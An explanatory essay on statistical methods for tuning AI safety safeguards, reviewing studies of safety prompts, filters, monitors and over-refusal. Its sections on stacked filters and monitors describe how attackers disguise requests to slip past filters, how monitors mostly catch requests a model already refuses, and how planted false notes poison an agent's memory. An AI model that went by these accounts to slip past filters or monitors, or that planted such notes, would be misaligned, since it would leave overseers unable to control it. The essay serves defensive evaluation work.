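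Krotka, Posch and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials*, simulated trials with four and ten drugs. Pooling all the controls produced too many false positives when outcomes improved over time. A regression with a separate level for each period kept the false-positive rate at the intended level and had more power than using concurrent controls alone. The gain disappeared when each drug started after the previous one had finished, because no other drug's patients spanned two periods to show how far outcomes had drifted. Tuning safeguards one at a time usually follows the same sequence. If the threshold test ends before the prompt test begins, the old control group adds nothing to an adjusted analysis.

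When tests do overlap, the regression assumes that time changes every group's outcome by the same amount. Suppose that in the first month the control group has 60 leaks a day and the group with the lower threshold has 28. In the second month, a group with a new prompt joins, and leaks in the lower-threshold group fall to 20. The regression applies this drop of 8 to the control group's first-month data and predicts 52 leaks a day. If leaks actually fell by the same ratio in every group, the control group has 43. With groups of equal size, the prediction gets a quarter of the weight and the control group's second-month data get the rest, so the estimate for the control group is 45, and the new prompt looks two leaks a day better than it is. Analyzing the logarithms of the leak counts would avoid this particular error.

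Another bias appears even when nothing drifts. Krotka, Posch and Bofill Roig (2025), in *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, consider a trial that checks the first drug when the second one joins, and drops the first if it looks poor. The first drug is more likely to survive if its early control patients did badly by chance. The analysis then reuses those patients to judge the second drug, which makes it look too good. By their formula, the bias when the first drug continues is a fifth of a standard error if that drug has no effect, the groups are of equal size and the trial drops the drug only if it is doing worse than the control. They propose a correction that removes much of the bias and keeps some of the added power. A company runs a similar risk if it builds on a threshold test because the early results looked good and then reuses that test's control group.

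The FDA prefers concurrent controls. It allows non-concurrent controls in rare cases, such as some trials in rare diseases, and wants that decision made before the trial starts so that nobody can add old controls after seeing a poor control group. Leaks are also rare, so an AI company may be tempted to use old controls. But it has far more users than a trial has patients, so it can usually run a new control group.

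### Checking a test while it runs

Checking an ordinary significance test repeatedly raises its false-alarm rate. The rate is 5% with one look at the end, about 8% with a second look halfway through, and about 19% with ten looks. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) defines always-valid p-values, which keep the false-alarm rate at its stated level no matter when the team stops.

One way to build such a test is to model it on betting. The team starts with one unit and bets at fair odds against the claim that the change has no effect. If the claim is true, the chance that the unit ever grows to 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the team looks, so the team can declare an effect as soon as it reaches 20. However, the margins of error at any given moment are wider than an ordinary test would give.

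*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) tested the approach on simulated surveys with no real effects, checking the results after every 10 respondents from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while the always-valid tests kept the false positive rate below 5%. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that Adobe offers to its customers.

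These methods correct for repeated looks at the data, but their estimates can still reflect conditions that no longer hold. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) describes a method that can detect an effect despite changing conditions, provided that the average effect eventually settles. Suppose a filter prevents 30 leaks a day for three weeks, until attackers find a way around it, and then causes 10 extra leaks a day for a week. Over the four weeks, it prevents an average of 20 leaks a day. An interval around that average can be valid even though the filter is now causing leaks.

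### Moving users to the better version

A fixed 50/50 split keeps half the users on the worse version until the test ends. Bandit algorithms shift users toward whichever version seems better. One of them, Thompson sampling, gives each new user a version with a probability equal to the current chance that that version is the best.

This can backfire when early users differ from later ones. In the fantasy football simulation, Thompson sampling produced fewer sign-ups than a plain A/B test in 267 of 300 runs, and it usually picked the wrong version. Frequent users arrived first, so it shifted traffic to the version they preferred and then assigned too few people to the other version to detect the mistake.

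Sahu and Wells (2026), in *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, calculate what it takes to keep up-to-date estimates for every version. Let K be the number of versions, w the width of the interval that the team wants, and L the most that any version's average result can drift over the whole experiment. If the drift has a limited speed, the additional loss from giving users worse versions grows in proportion to

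(K/w²) × (1 + L/w)

apart from logarithmic factors. The first part is the number of observations needed for one precise estimate of each version. The second is roughly how many times the team has to collect them afresh. For example, if leak rates can drift by up to 10 percentage points over 100 days and the team wants an interval 2 points wide, data more than about 20 days old are no longer good enough. Halving the width takes four times as many observations without drift, and close to eight times as many when drift is fast.

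The loss is unavoidable even if one version is best throughout, because a company has to keep some users on a weaker alternative to know how much a safeguard currently helps. Sahu and Wells propose trying every version equally often at the start of each block of time, then using a bandit algorithm to choose versions for the rest of the block.

Their guarantee requires the team to know the maximum speed of drift in advance. Sahu and Wells prove that the team can't always learn it from the data, because an algorithm that avoids the worse versions may not collect enough information to rule out faster changes. A new attack that spreads overnight would exceed almost any limit the team had assumed.

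### Switching the whole system

The A/B test of the strict threshold failed because both groups shared the same attackers. A switchback experiment avoids this by giving everyone the same version at any one time and alternating between the two versions, for instance by week. Ride-hailing companies use switchbacks because riders under two different pricing rules in one city would compete for the same drivers.

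In the threshold example, strict weeks would eventually have 94 leaks a day and lenient weeks 72, so the team would see that the strict threshold makes things worse. But the comparison works only if attackers return to plain requests whenever the lenient threshold returns. If they keep using their disguises, lenient weeks have 136 leaks a day, and the strict threshold looks better by 42.

Effects that last beyond a switch are called carryover. Hu and Wager allow outside conditions to change in any way, but they assume that the influence of past settings fades exponentially. They show that halving the error of a standard switchback requires running it about eight times as long with carryover, compared with four times as long without it. Discarding the data from a burn-in period after each switch restores nearly all of the lost speed. The assumption of exponential fading rules out effects that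 persist or build up, which probably include a disguise that attackers have learned.

Precision is another weakness of switchback experiments. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) explains that precision depends on the number of assignments, so a product that switches weekly gets only 52 observations a year even if it has millions of users. *Experimentation Under Non-stationary Interference* (2025) extends the theory to networks of users whose connections change over time, but assumes that the treatment doesn't cause those changes. That assumption would fail if attackers responded to a new filter by sharing a way around it.

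### Keeping a group on the old settings

A long-term holdout keeps a small random group on the old settings for months after everyone else has switched to the new ones. Because this concurrent control continues after the rollout, it can show whether the decision to switch is still right. Facebook's group without some of the quality rules was a holdout, and a one-month test would have missed the eventual drop in activity.

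*Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) discusses two problems with long experiments: unstable cookies, which can move a returning user into the other group, and survivorship bias. For example, if users who dislike refusals leave the product, the remaining users complain less, and the filter that drove people away can seem to be growing more popular. A team can limit this bias by counting everyone it assigned to each group, including those who left.

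A holdout also can't separate a user's immediate reaction from what the user has learned over time. Haulk and colleagues describe a design from Google that separates them by giving one group the new version continuously and other users the new version for a single day. The difference between the two groups on that day is the part of the effect that comes from long exposure.

If the holdout group keeps only the old threshold and gets every other update, the team can measure what the threshold change contributes to the current system. If the group keeps all the old settings, the team can tell whether the later changes have helped overall, but not which ones to reverse.

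In the June example, a holdout with 2% of users on the old threshold would reveal one part of the problem, the extra false refusals, almost at once. The current threshold blocks 1,980 harmless requests a day across the product and the old one would block 495, so the holdout would have about 10 false refusals a day, compared with 40 in a group of the same size on the current threshold. Confirming that the current threshold reduces leaks would take about three months, because attacks are so rare that the holdout would have only one leak every three days, compared with one a week in the other group.

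## Laboratory experiments that cross prompts, models and filters

In a laboratory, researchers can give the same requests to every combination of settings, so any difference in the results comes from the settings or from randomness in the model's replies.

### Two prompts in a phishing test

In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested language models as email agents that decide whether a link is safe to open. The operator gives the agent a system prompt that sets its general role and a user prompt that presents each email and asks for a verdict. Litvak wrote a neutral and a security-minded version of each prompt and tried all four combinations on two Google models. The table shows recall, the share of phishing emails that the model blocked.

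| Model | Both prompts neutral | Only the user prompt security-minded | Only the system prompt security-minded | Both security-minded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.8% | 67.4% | 98.5% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.1% | 71.1% | 97.8% | 93.1% |

On Gemini 3 Flash, the security-minded user prompt raises recall by 14.6 points when the system prompt is neutral but lowers it by 12.8 points when the system prompt is also security-minded. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, −12.8 minus 14.6, or −27.4 points. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it is −30.7 points.

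Gemini 3 Flash's recall was 98.5% with one of the prompts but fell to 85.7% with both. The 100% limit on recall can't explain this drop, because a ceiling can only shrink an effect, not reverse it. If the two prompts had reduced missed emails by independent ratios, the model would have missed about 1% of phishing emails with both, but it missed 14.3%. Because the effect reverses, measuring recall on a different scale wouldn't remove the interaction. The drop is also too large to be chance, since it would be about 3.5 standard errors even with only 100 emails per combination.

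Suppose a team starts with both prompts neutral and wants the highest recall. Its result depends on how it searches.

| Method | Final choice | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt first, then user prompt | Security system prompt only | 98.5% | 97.8% |
| User prompt first, then system prompt | Both | 85.7% | 93.1% |
| User prompt first, then system prompt, then retest the user prompt | Security system prompt only | 98.5% | 97.8% |
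| Adopt every change with a positive main effect | Both | 85.7% | 93.1% |
| Test both changes as a package | Both | 85.7% | 93.1% |
| Compare all four combinations | Security system prompt only | 98.5% | 97.8% |

The team that changes the user prompt first sees recall rise from 52.8% to 67.4%, and then to 85.7% when it changes the system prompt. The final system still lets through 143 of every 1,000 phishing emails. One more test, of the old user prompt with the new system prompt, would show the team a combination that lets through only 15.

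A team that tests the changes together can still choose badly if it looks only at averages. The user prompt's main effect on Gemini 3 Flash is +0.9 points, the average of +14.6 and −12.8, so a team choosing by main effects would adopt it. As in Frey and colleagues' simulations, choosing by main effects can do worse than a one-at-a-time search when interactions are strong.

These results cover only recall, and a model that blocks every email has a recall of 100%. Litvak's larger benchmark, with 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails, measured both missed phishing and blocked legitimate mail. On average, the 11 models caught 57% of the phishing emails and blocked 23% of the legitimate ones when given a minimal instruction. With a security-first instruction, they caught 93% and blocked 57%. In an inbox where 1% of emails are phishing, switching to the security-first instruction would block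 about 94 more legitimate emails for each additional phishing email caught. The combination with 98.5% recall may also block many more legitimate emails, in which case a team that counts both errors might prefer one of the other combinations.

### The same prompt on different models

The larger benchmark tests each of the 11 models with ten prompting strategies, producing 220,000 verdicts. The share of phishing emails that GPT-4o-mini let through ranged from under 1% to 97%, depending on the prompt.

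False positives (legitimate emails that are blocked) show the interaction between prompt and model most clearly. One of Litvak's prompts told the model to judge an email mainly by whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. A longer version also allowed it to block a matching email if something else looked suspicious. This addition raised the false positive rate by 2.6 points, to 2.8%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 65 points, to 67.6%, on Claude Haiku 4.5. A team that tuned the longer prompt on Gemini and then switched to Haiku without changing it would block about two-thirds of legitimate emails.

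Litvak also found that narrow instructions can weaken models that already detect phishing well. Haiku's recall fell from an average of 94.6% under six general prompts to 75.4% under one narrow prompt. But under the general prompts it also blocked 81% of legitimate mail, so much of its recall came from blocking most mail. Haiku did far better overall with the best of three narrow prompts, catching 90.9% of phishing and blocking 7.1% of legitimate mail.

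Other experiments find that the value of a safeguard depends on the model. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) compares safety instructions in an AI agent's system prompt with a guardrail that intervenes while the agent is working. The instructions' effect on the safety score ranged from −0.3 points for GPT-5.2 Pro to +5.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The guardrail added 2.8 and 7.7 points for the same two models. Both comparisons are with an unprotected agent, so they don't show how much the instructions add once the guardrail is in place. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), set in a simulated control room, found that the same defences could reduce successful attacks on one model and increase them on another.

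Parts of a single prompt can interact too. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that adding a few worked examples made safety prompts 2.0% more effective on average when they gave the model a role, but 6.6% less effective when they described a task.

A student experiment for a Harvard course on AI safety came closest to crossing prompts with refusal training. It tested all eight combinations of three system prompts (a few sentences, a list of principles and thirty lines of rules) on two small models, one of which had extra safety training. On the model without that training, any of the prompts greatly increased refusals of harmful requests. The safety-trained model refused 98–100% of a set of difficult but harmless requests whatever the prompt, so changing the prompt could do little to reduce its false refusals. With suitable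 prompts, the other model came within 5% of the safety-trained model's refusal rate on harmful requests and made about half as many false refusals on the difficult set. The results varied widely between the three runs, and the two models had different architectures, so the extra training may not explain the whole difference.

An interaction that matters can still explain only a small share of the variance in safety results, because most of the variation in yes-or-no outcomes lies between individual requests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which seems to show that interactions matter little, varied the scaffold, the software that divides a task and passes the pieces to a model. It found that the interaction between scaffold and benchmark explained 1.5% of the variance, and the interaction between model and benchmark explained 1.9%. By the same kind of calculation, Litvak's 27-point interaction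 on Gemini 3 Flash explains 2.6% of the variation between individual emails.

### Better judgement or more refusals

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 72 system prompts and found that system prompts mostly change a model's criterion (how readily it refuses), not its discriminability. The prompts came from eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing or asking for clarification. Each family had three levels of clarity, from a vague instruction to an explicit one with a fallback rule for uncertain cases, and three wordings per level. Ten of the 13 models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt.

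The next table gives partial η², the share of the variation that a factor explains after we set aside what the other factors explain.

| Factor | Criterion | Discriminability |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt family | 0.286 | 0.080 |
| Clarity | 0.188 | 0.014 |
| Model | 0.942 | 0.914 |

All 13 models refused more readily under the prompts that put refusal first than under those that put answering first. The average criterion was 0.302 for the refusal prompts and 0.553 for the answering prompts. In the hypothetical product, where 1,000 of 100,000 requests are harmful, switching a model with a near-average discriminability of 2.4 from the answering prompts to the refusal prompts would add about 36 false refusals for each additional harmful request refused.

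Clearer instructions had a similar effect. The criterion fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit prompts and 0.363 with explicit prompts that included a fallback, while discriminability stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. A team that makes a vague safety prompt more precise should therefore check its false-refusal rate, even if it only meant to clarify the prompt.

The analysis of these two measures estimated only main effects. Each of the 312 combinations of model, family and clarity had one value, so the variation that the main effects don't explain is a mixture of interactions and noise. The published statistics imply that this remainder is 5.6% of the total variation in criterion, compared with 3.5% for family and clarity together. Effects specific to one model or one pairing could therefore be as large as the average effects of the prompts, but this analysis can't separate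 them from noise.

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on only 28 to 30 requests each. Eight of the requests given to all 13 models were unsafe, so one request could change a model's hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. The main finding holds without the frontier models. Among the other ten, prompt family had a larger effect on criterion (partial η² = 0.360) than on discriminability (partial η² = 0.063). A small language model classified the replies and agreed with a human rater on 72 of 105, including 18 of the 21 the human called refusals.

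Litvak's narrow prompts improved discriminability much more. Under the six general prompts, GPT-4o-mini caught an average of 33% of phishing emails and blocked an average of 15% of legitimate ones, a discriminability of about 0.6. With its best narrow prompt, it caught 93.7% and blocked 3.8%, a discriminability of about 3.3. That prompt specified a concrete feature, matching domains, that separated the two kinds of email almost perfectly in the benchmark. Most safety prompts instead state a priority and leave the model to work out which requests it applies to.

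### Four prompt snippets and a filter

*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) tested combinations of system prompts and filter settings on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The system prompt could include any of four safety snippets, and the filter could be off, "mild" or "strict". Two snippets addressed jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. One told the model to ignore requests to bypass those rules, and the other told it not to play the part of an unsafe system. The remaining two addressed malware, one with a general ban and the other with specific guidance on refusing harmful coding requests. The experiment ran each of the 48 combinations on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreak attempts and 50 harmless requests.

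The mode names are misleading because the strict filter blocks less than the mild one. The mild filter replaces a reply with a fixed refusal if its harm score is at least 0.5, while the strict filter does so only if the score is at least 0.8. Averaged over 47 of the 48 prompt combinations, the published results give the following shares of final replies that a classifier rated harmful.

| Filter | Malware requests | Jailbreak attempts | Harmless requests |
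|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 49.9% | 98.0% | 39.3% |
| Mild (0.5) | 43.5% | 89.8% | 22.6% |
| Strict (0.8) | 47.5% | 92.4% | 28.1% |

The 32 combinations with the filter off or mild form a complete factorial design, from which we can calculate the effect of each snippet. On malware requests, in percentage points:

| Snippet | Effect with filter off | Effect with mild filter | Main effect | Interaction with filter |
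|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore requests to bypass rules | +5.3 | −0.5 | +2.4 | −5.8 |
| Refuse unsafe role-play | −3.8 | −3.5 | −3.6 | +0.3 |
| General malware ban | +1.8 | 0.0 | +0.9 | −1.8 |
| Specific malware refusals | +1.3 | 0.0 | +0.6 | −1.3 |

The mild filter's main effect is −6.4 points. Interactions among three or more settings are usually mostly noise, and their size here implies a standard error of about 1 point for main effects and 2 points for two-way interactions. The filter and the role-play snippet clearly lowered the measured rate. The two malware snippets had no detectable effect on malware. The interaction of −5.8 points is nearly three standard errors, but chance alone would make the largest of ten two-way interactions that big about 9% of the time.

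The grid also shows how one lucky result can mislead a team that tunes one setting at a time. With no snippets, the strict filter reduced the malware rate from 48% to 38%, which Abdulkadir cites as the effect of filtering. Averaged over the 15 prompt combinations with results for both modes, the drop is only 2.7 points. The mild filter blocks everything the strict one would, yet its rate with no snippets was 44%, so the strict filter's apparent advantage probably reflects randomness in the model's replies. A team that kept the strict filter because of that 38% would then reject all four snippets, since adding any one of them gave a rate between 44% and 54%. Measuring the current setting again alongside each candidate would reveal this kind of lucky result.

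A more serious flaw is that the filter and the judge are the same classifier, which scores the request and the reply together. Abdulkadir acknowledges that the two will share blind spots, but this setup could also count refusals as successful jailbreaks. The mild filter has already replaced every reply that scored 0.5 or more with a fixed refusal. If the judge uses the same cut-off, the only replies it can still count as harmful are these refusals, flagged because the request looks harmful. The 90% success rate for jailbreaks would then consist entirely of refusals.

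The figures for harmless requests have the same problem. With the filter off, the classifier flagged 39% of the replies, so the mild filter would presumably have turned about that many into refusals. Yet the measured rate appeared to improve, falling to 23%. The grid is therefore more useful as a lesson in method than as evidence about how prompts and filters combine.

Abdulkadir then tested whether an automated search could avoid running the whole grid. Optuna, a program that uses earlier results to choose what to try next, ran 24 trials with only 10 requests of each kind, and Abdulkadir retested the best five with all 50. The search found settings about as good as the best in the grid in roughly an eighth of the time. The grid needed 7,200 replies, and the search needed 1,470, including the retests.

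However, almost any search that turned on the mild filter would have done well. The score gave a weight of 0.4 to each of the two attack rates and 0.1 each to the harmless rate and delay. With delay left out of the score, an average combination with the mild filter achieves about 80% of the possible improvement over the unprotected model. Ten requests of each kind are enough to detect a large effect, but not to reliably separate snippets whose effects are a few points.

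### An input filter and an output filter

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, studied the thresholds of two filters around a small Qwen model. Both filters used Jev, a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no judgement. The simpler filter blocks any request that scores 0.5 or more. The tiered filter blocks requests that score 0.9 or more, lets those below 0.3 straight through, and checks Qwen's reply to anything in between.

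These filters block text but never change it, so the researchers could generate and score one set of replies and then calculate the result of any combination of thresholds. They used 720 requests labelled harmful and 250 harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 527 (73.2%) | 3 (1.2%) |
| Input filter, threshold 0.5 | 17 (2.4%) | 27 (10.8%) |
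| Tiered, without the output check | 47 (6.5%) | 4 (1.6%) |
| Tiered, with the output check | 40 (5.6%) | 10 (4.0%) |
| Input filter, retuned to 0.765 | 33 (4.6%) | 10 (4.0%) |
| Tiered, all three thresholds retuned | 28 (3.9%) | 10 (4.0%) |

At the original thresholds, the tiered arrangement answered more harmful requests than the single input filter but refused far fewer harmless ones. This difference reflected the choice of thresholds more than the value of an output check. With a higher threshold, the single filter refused ten harmless requests, the same number as the tiered arrangement, and answered seven fewer harmful ones. Tuning all three thresholds jointly reduced the tiered arrangement's harmful answers from 40 to 28 with no additional false refusals. Only five of that reduction of 12 came from having a second stage rather than a well-tuned single filter.

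The best output threshold also depended on how many harmless requests the system was allowed to refuse. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari allowed 4%, the best combination blocked requests scoring 0.80 or higher and replies scoring 0.45 or higher. When they allowed 10%, those thresholds fell to 0.55 and 0.15. A team that set the output threshold for one allowance and then adjusted only the input filter for the other would miss the better combination, at least on these requests.

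The gain from the second stage may not be real, because the researchers chose these thresholds on the same requests they used to measure it. When they instead tuned both arrangements on 60% of the requests and tested them on the rest, the best tiered setting used no output check. Both arrangements answered 2.8% of harmful requests and refused 14% of harmless ones, although the limit on refusals during tuning had been 10%. The test portion had only about 100 harmless requests, so an overshoot of that size could be chance, but a team should also expect overshoot when it picks the best of many thresholds on a small sample.

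An "answered" request in this study isn't always a leak. One of the researchers read 40 replies that the unfiltered model had given to harmful requests and found that six were safe. Of the 13 replies that the output check blocked, six were also safe.

### Test requests and live traffic

The combined rates in the Jev study depend on how many harmful requests its designers took from each of two collections. They used 520 from AdvBench, which the filter recognised easily, and 200 from XSTest, which were harder for it to recognise. With the original input filter, the model answered 0.4% of the AdvBench requests and 7.5% of those from XSTest. If the proportions had been reversed, the combined rate would have been 5.5% instead of 2.4%, and the tiered arrangement's rate would have been 13.5% instead of 5.6%. Operators can't tell which of these rates to expect unless they know which collection the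 attacks on their own systems resemble.

The mix of harmful and harmless requests matters as well. The output check in the Jev study stopped seven harmful answers and six harmless ones, which may look acceptable in a set that is three quarters harmful. If only 1% of requests were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the check would block about 240 harmless replies for each harmful one. The real number would probably be lower, because XSTest's harmless requests are designed to sound alarming, such as a question about how to choke an opponent in judo. Ordinary users rarely ask such questions, so a sample of their requests would be needed to measure how often the check blocks harmless replies in practice.

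A test set can also contain a regularity that a tuned prompt exploits. In 98.4% of Litvak's legitimate emails, the sender's domain matched the link's domain, so the prompt that relied on matching domains blocked very few of them. But people also send links to shared documents and video meetings on other companies' sites. When Litvak tried the prompt on 100 such legitimate emails, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72%, up from 3.8% in the main benchmark, and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89%, up from 1.1%. If a fifth of a company's legitimate mail had such links, GPT-4o-mini would block about 17% of all its legitimate mail.

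Interactions can change with the traffic in the same way. Litvak's figure of −27.4 points comes from one set of machine-written phishing emails, two pairs of prompts and a model as it was in March 2026. The experiment shows that the order of tuning can matter, but a team with other emails would have to run the four combinations again to learn which order matters for its own product, and in which direction.

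The prompts in a fixed test set don't change in response to a safeguard, whereas real users may reword harmless requests after a refusal, and attackers may change their attacks when a filter begins to catch them. A laboratory test would therefore have produced the same error as the replay in the earlier example, where attackers responded to a strict threshold by disguising more of their requests.

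## Laboratory experiments on stacked filters and monitors

Developers usually test filters on collections of harmful requests without checking which requests the protected model would answer. A filter can therefore score well by catching requests the model would have refused anyway, even though blocking those requests prevents no leaks.

### Catching what the model already refuses

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote 647 harmful requests in several wordings each and sampled eight replies to every version from Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model. A request counted as answered if the model complied at least once. Seven filters then scored the requests. Four were text classifiers, two were probes of the model's internal activations, and the last, Latent Guard, compared those activations with examples of harmful and harmless requests. Karne calls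 all seven monitors, but each scores a single request, as a filter does. Karne set each filter's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless requests from real chats.

The table covers the wording that the model answered most often. It answered 340 of the requests and refused 307.

| Filter | Flagged, all requests | Flagged, refused requests | Flagged, answered requests | Ratio of refused to answered |
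|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Linear probe | 43% | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |

Every filter caught refused requests more often than answered ones. The attention probe was the best of the seven on refused requests, but it caught only 22% of the answered ones, compared with 55% for gpt-oss-safeguard. This weakness would be hard to see on an ordinary benchmark. The model answered only 60 of the 647 requests in their original wording, so more than nine-tenths of a filter's score would come from requests that the model refuses anyway.

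Suppose the model in the hypothetical product would answer 100 of the 1,000 harmful requests it receives each day. A new filter catches 600 of the 1,000 and also blocks 990 harmless requests. If the filter catches answered and refused requests equally often, it prevents 60 leaks and causes about 17 false refusals for each leak prevented. If it catches refused requests 3.2 times as often, like the two probes, it prevents only 20 leaks and causes about 50 false refusals for each. The model's own refusals and the filter are the two layers in the two-layer formula, and in the second case their failures overlap.

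A team that changes the model's training or its system prompt should measure the filter's contribution again. This takes a few thousand replies and a way to judge them. If the filter reads only the request, its old scores remain valid. Catching a request that the model would refuse anyway can still help a company find abusive accounts, and it protects users if a later update weakens the model's refusals.

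The gap remained when Karne varied the threshold to flag between 0.1% and 10% of harmless requests. Wherever a filter caught any answered requests, it caught refused ones more often. The threshold also depended heavily on which harmless requests Karne used to set it. Thresholds that flagged 1% of the first collection of chats flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of a second. Resetting them to flag 1% of the second collection changed which filter was best. Of 344 requests that the model refused in one wording and answered in another, the number missed by gpt-oss-safeguard rose from about 160 to 270, while the number missed by WildGuard rose from 177 to 258.

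Retraining a filter helped much more. After Karne trained Qwen3Guard on several wordings of harmful and harmless requests, it caught 89% of answered requests that it had not seen in training, up from 24%, and still flagged about 1% of ordinary chats. But false positives rose from 0.4% to 9.4% on XSTest, the collection of harmless requests that sound alarming. Further changes to the training reduced that figure to 4.8% and left the catch rate almost unchanged.

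### Two filters with one false-refusal budget

Karne also tested all 21 pairs of filters on the 344 requests, blocking a request if either filter flagged it. The best single filter, gpt-oss-safeguard, left 153 leaks. Adding WildGuard at its own 1% threshold reduced them to 108, but the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless requests. When Karne loosened gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold to flag the same share on its own, it left 116 leaks, so adding the second filter prevented only eight more leaks than loosening the first.

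When Karne tightened both thresholds so that the pair flagged at most 1% of harmless requests in total, the pair left 163 leaks. No other pair left fewer, and all seven filters together left 184. The difference between 153 and 163 could be due to chance, so the second filter had no detectable benefit at this 1% limit.

Overlapping misses explain only part of this result. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than they would have if their misses were independent, but the excess was never more than 23 of the 344. Even if the misses had been independent, the best pair would have had 149 leaks, only four fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Most of the loss came from tightening both thresholds to stay within the budget.

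The test also gave both filters in a pair equally strict thresholds, as the early face detectors did with their stages. A team could instead let gpt-oss-safeguard flag 0.9% of harmless requests and WildGuard 0.1%. On the same requests, the best split does at least as well as the best single filter, because one possible split gives that filter the whole budget. Karne's results are therefore evidence against splitting a budget equally, but a second filter might still be worthwhile with a better split.

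Karne also tried averaging each request's ranks on the two filters and setting one threshold on the average, instead of blocking a request when either filter flagged it. This can catch a request that both filters score as moderately suspicious. It reduced leaks to 133 for WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, but did worse than the best single filter for the other 20 pairs.

### Refusals that no layer produces alone

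Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven layers around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and found more false refusals than separate tests had suggested. Two filters looked for statistically unusual text, a guard model classified requests and replies, and two probes read the model's activations at different depths. The other two layers changed the model's output. One was a system prompt that encouraged refusals, and the other gave the model several slightly altered copies of each request and took a majority vote.

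The researchers tested each layer alone, and then the whole stack, on 100 harmless prompts.

| Arrangement | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Model without safeguards | 8% |
| Either unusual-text filter | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 15% |
| Majority vote | 20% |
| Middle-layer probe | 26% |
| Guard model | 26% |
| System prompt | 39% |
| At least one of the seven, tested separately | 60% |
| Prediction if the seven refused independently | 81% |
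| Assembled stack | 83% |

The combined figure from the separate tests is 60% instead of 81% because the layers tend to refuse the same harmless prompts. The assembled stack refused every harmless prompt that any layer had refused alone, plus 23 that none had. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these extra refusals mainly to the system prompt and the majority vote, which together can make the model refuse a request that it answers under either one alone.

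The match between 81% and 83% is largely a coincidence, so the last two rows don't show that the layers are nearly independent. Each layer's rate includes prompts that the model refuses without any safeguards, so the 81% effectively counts the model's own refusals seven times. If every rate includes the same eight prompts, counting them once and treating only the additional refusals as independent gives about 68%.

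Separate tests also overstated the stack's protection against attacks wherever the researchers had enough successful attacks to compare. The guard model provided most of that protection. Its contribution to false refusals depends on how a team measures it. Removing the guard from the full stack lowered refusals of harmless prompts by only one percentage point, from 83% to 82%, while adding it to the unprotected model raised them by 18 points. A team that removed the guard because of the 18-point increase would therefore barely reduce the stack's false refusals, whereas keeping only the guard would reduce them from 83% to 26%.

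These rates are weak evidence about current products. The two models in the study, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b, are small and date from 2023. Llama-2 refused half of the harmless prompts without any safeguards and all of them with the full stack, so its results couldn't confirm how the layers combine. The prompts were also harmless counterparts of harmful requests, which makes false refusals much more common than in ordinary traffic. The middle-layer probe blocked 26% of them at a threshold meant to block 1% of general instructions. But newer models also respond to system prompts, so a team can't assume that testing each layer separately will reveal every refusal in its stack.

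### Four defences for an agent's memory

Some agents save notes from conversations and retrieve them later, so an attacker who plants a false note can influence the agent long after the conversation ends. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured the drawbacks of four defences against such attacks when nobody is attacking.

Sanitisation blocks messages that contain suspicious phrases, and provenance checking blocks messages that did not come from the user. Anomaly detection uses a language model to judge each message before the agent saves anything from it, and a reranker uses one to judge each saved memory when the agent retrieves it. Bhowmik tested the undefended agent, each defence alone and all four together on five long conversations, three times each. Every run had 750 messages and 255 questions.

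| Defence | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Extra tokens | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | +0.7 | 0% | None |
| Provenance checking | +0.8 | 0% | None |
| Anomaly detection | +4.7 | 1.5% | 0.4% of messages |
| Reranker | +0.6 | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories |
| All four | +4.7 | 4.5% | 0.4% of messages, 1.3% of memories |

No defence measurably reduced accuracy, although the experiment could easily have missed a loss of one or two points. Bhowmik doesn't treat the 4.7-point gains as a benefit. Blocking one message changes the memories the agent saves afterwards, and even provenance checking, which blocked nothing, appeared to raise accuracy by nine points in one conversation.

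Some of the reranker's errors also didn't affect accuracy, because most of the memories it withheld weren't needed for a correct answer. It withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions, and a reviewer found good reason for only two of 50 sampled decisions.

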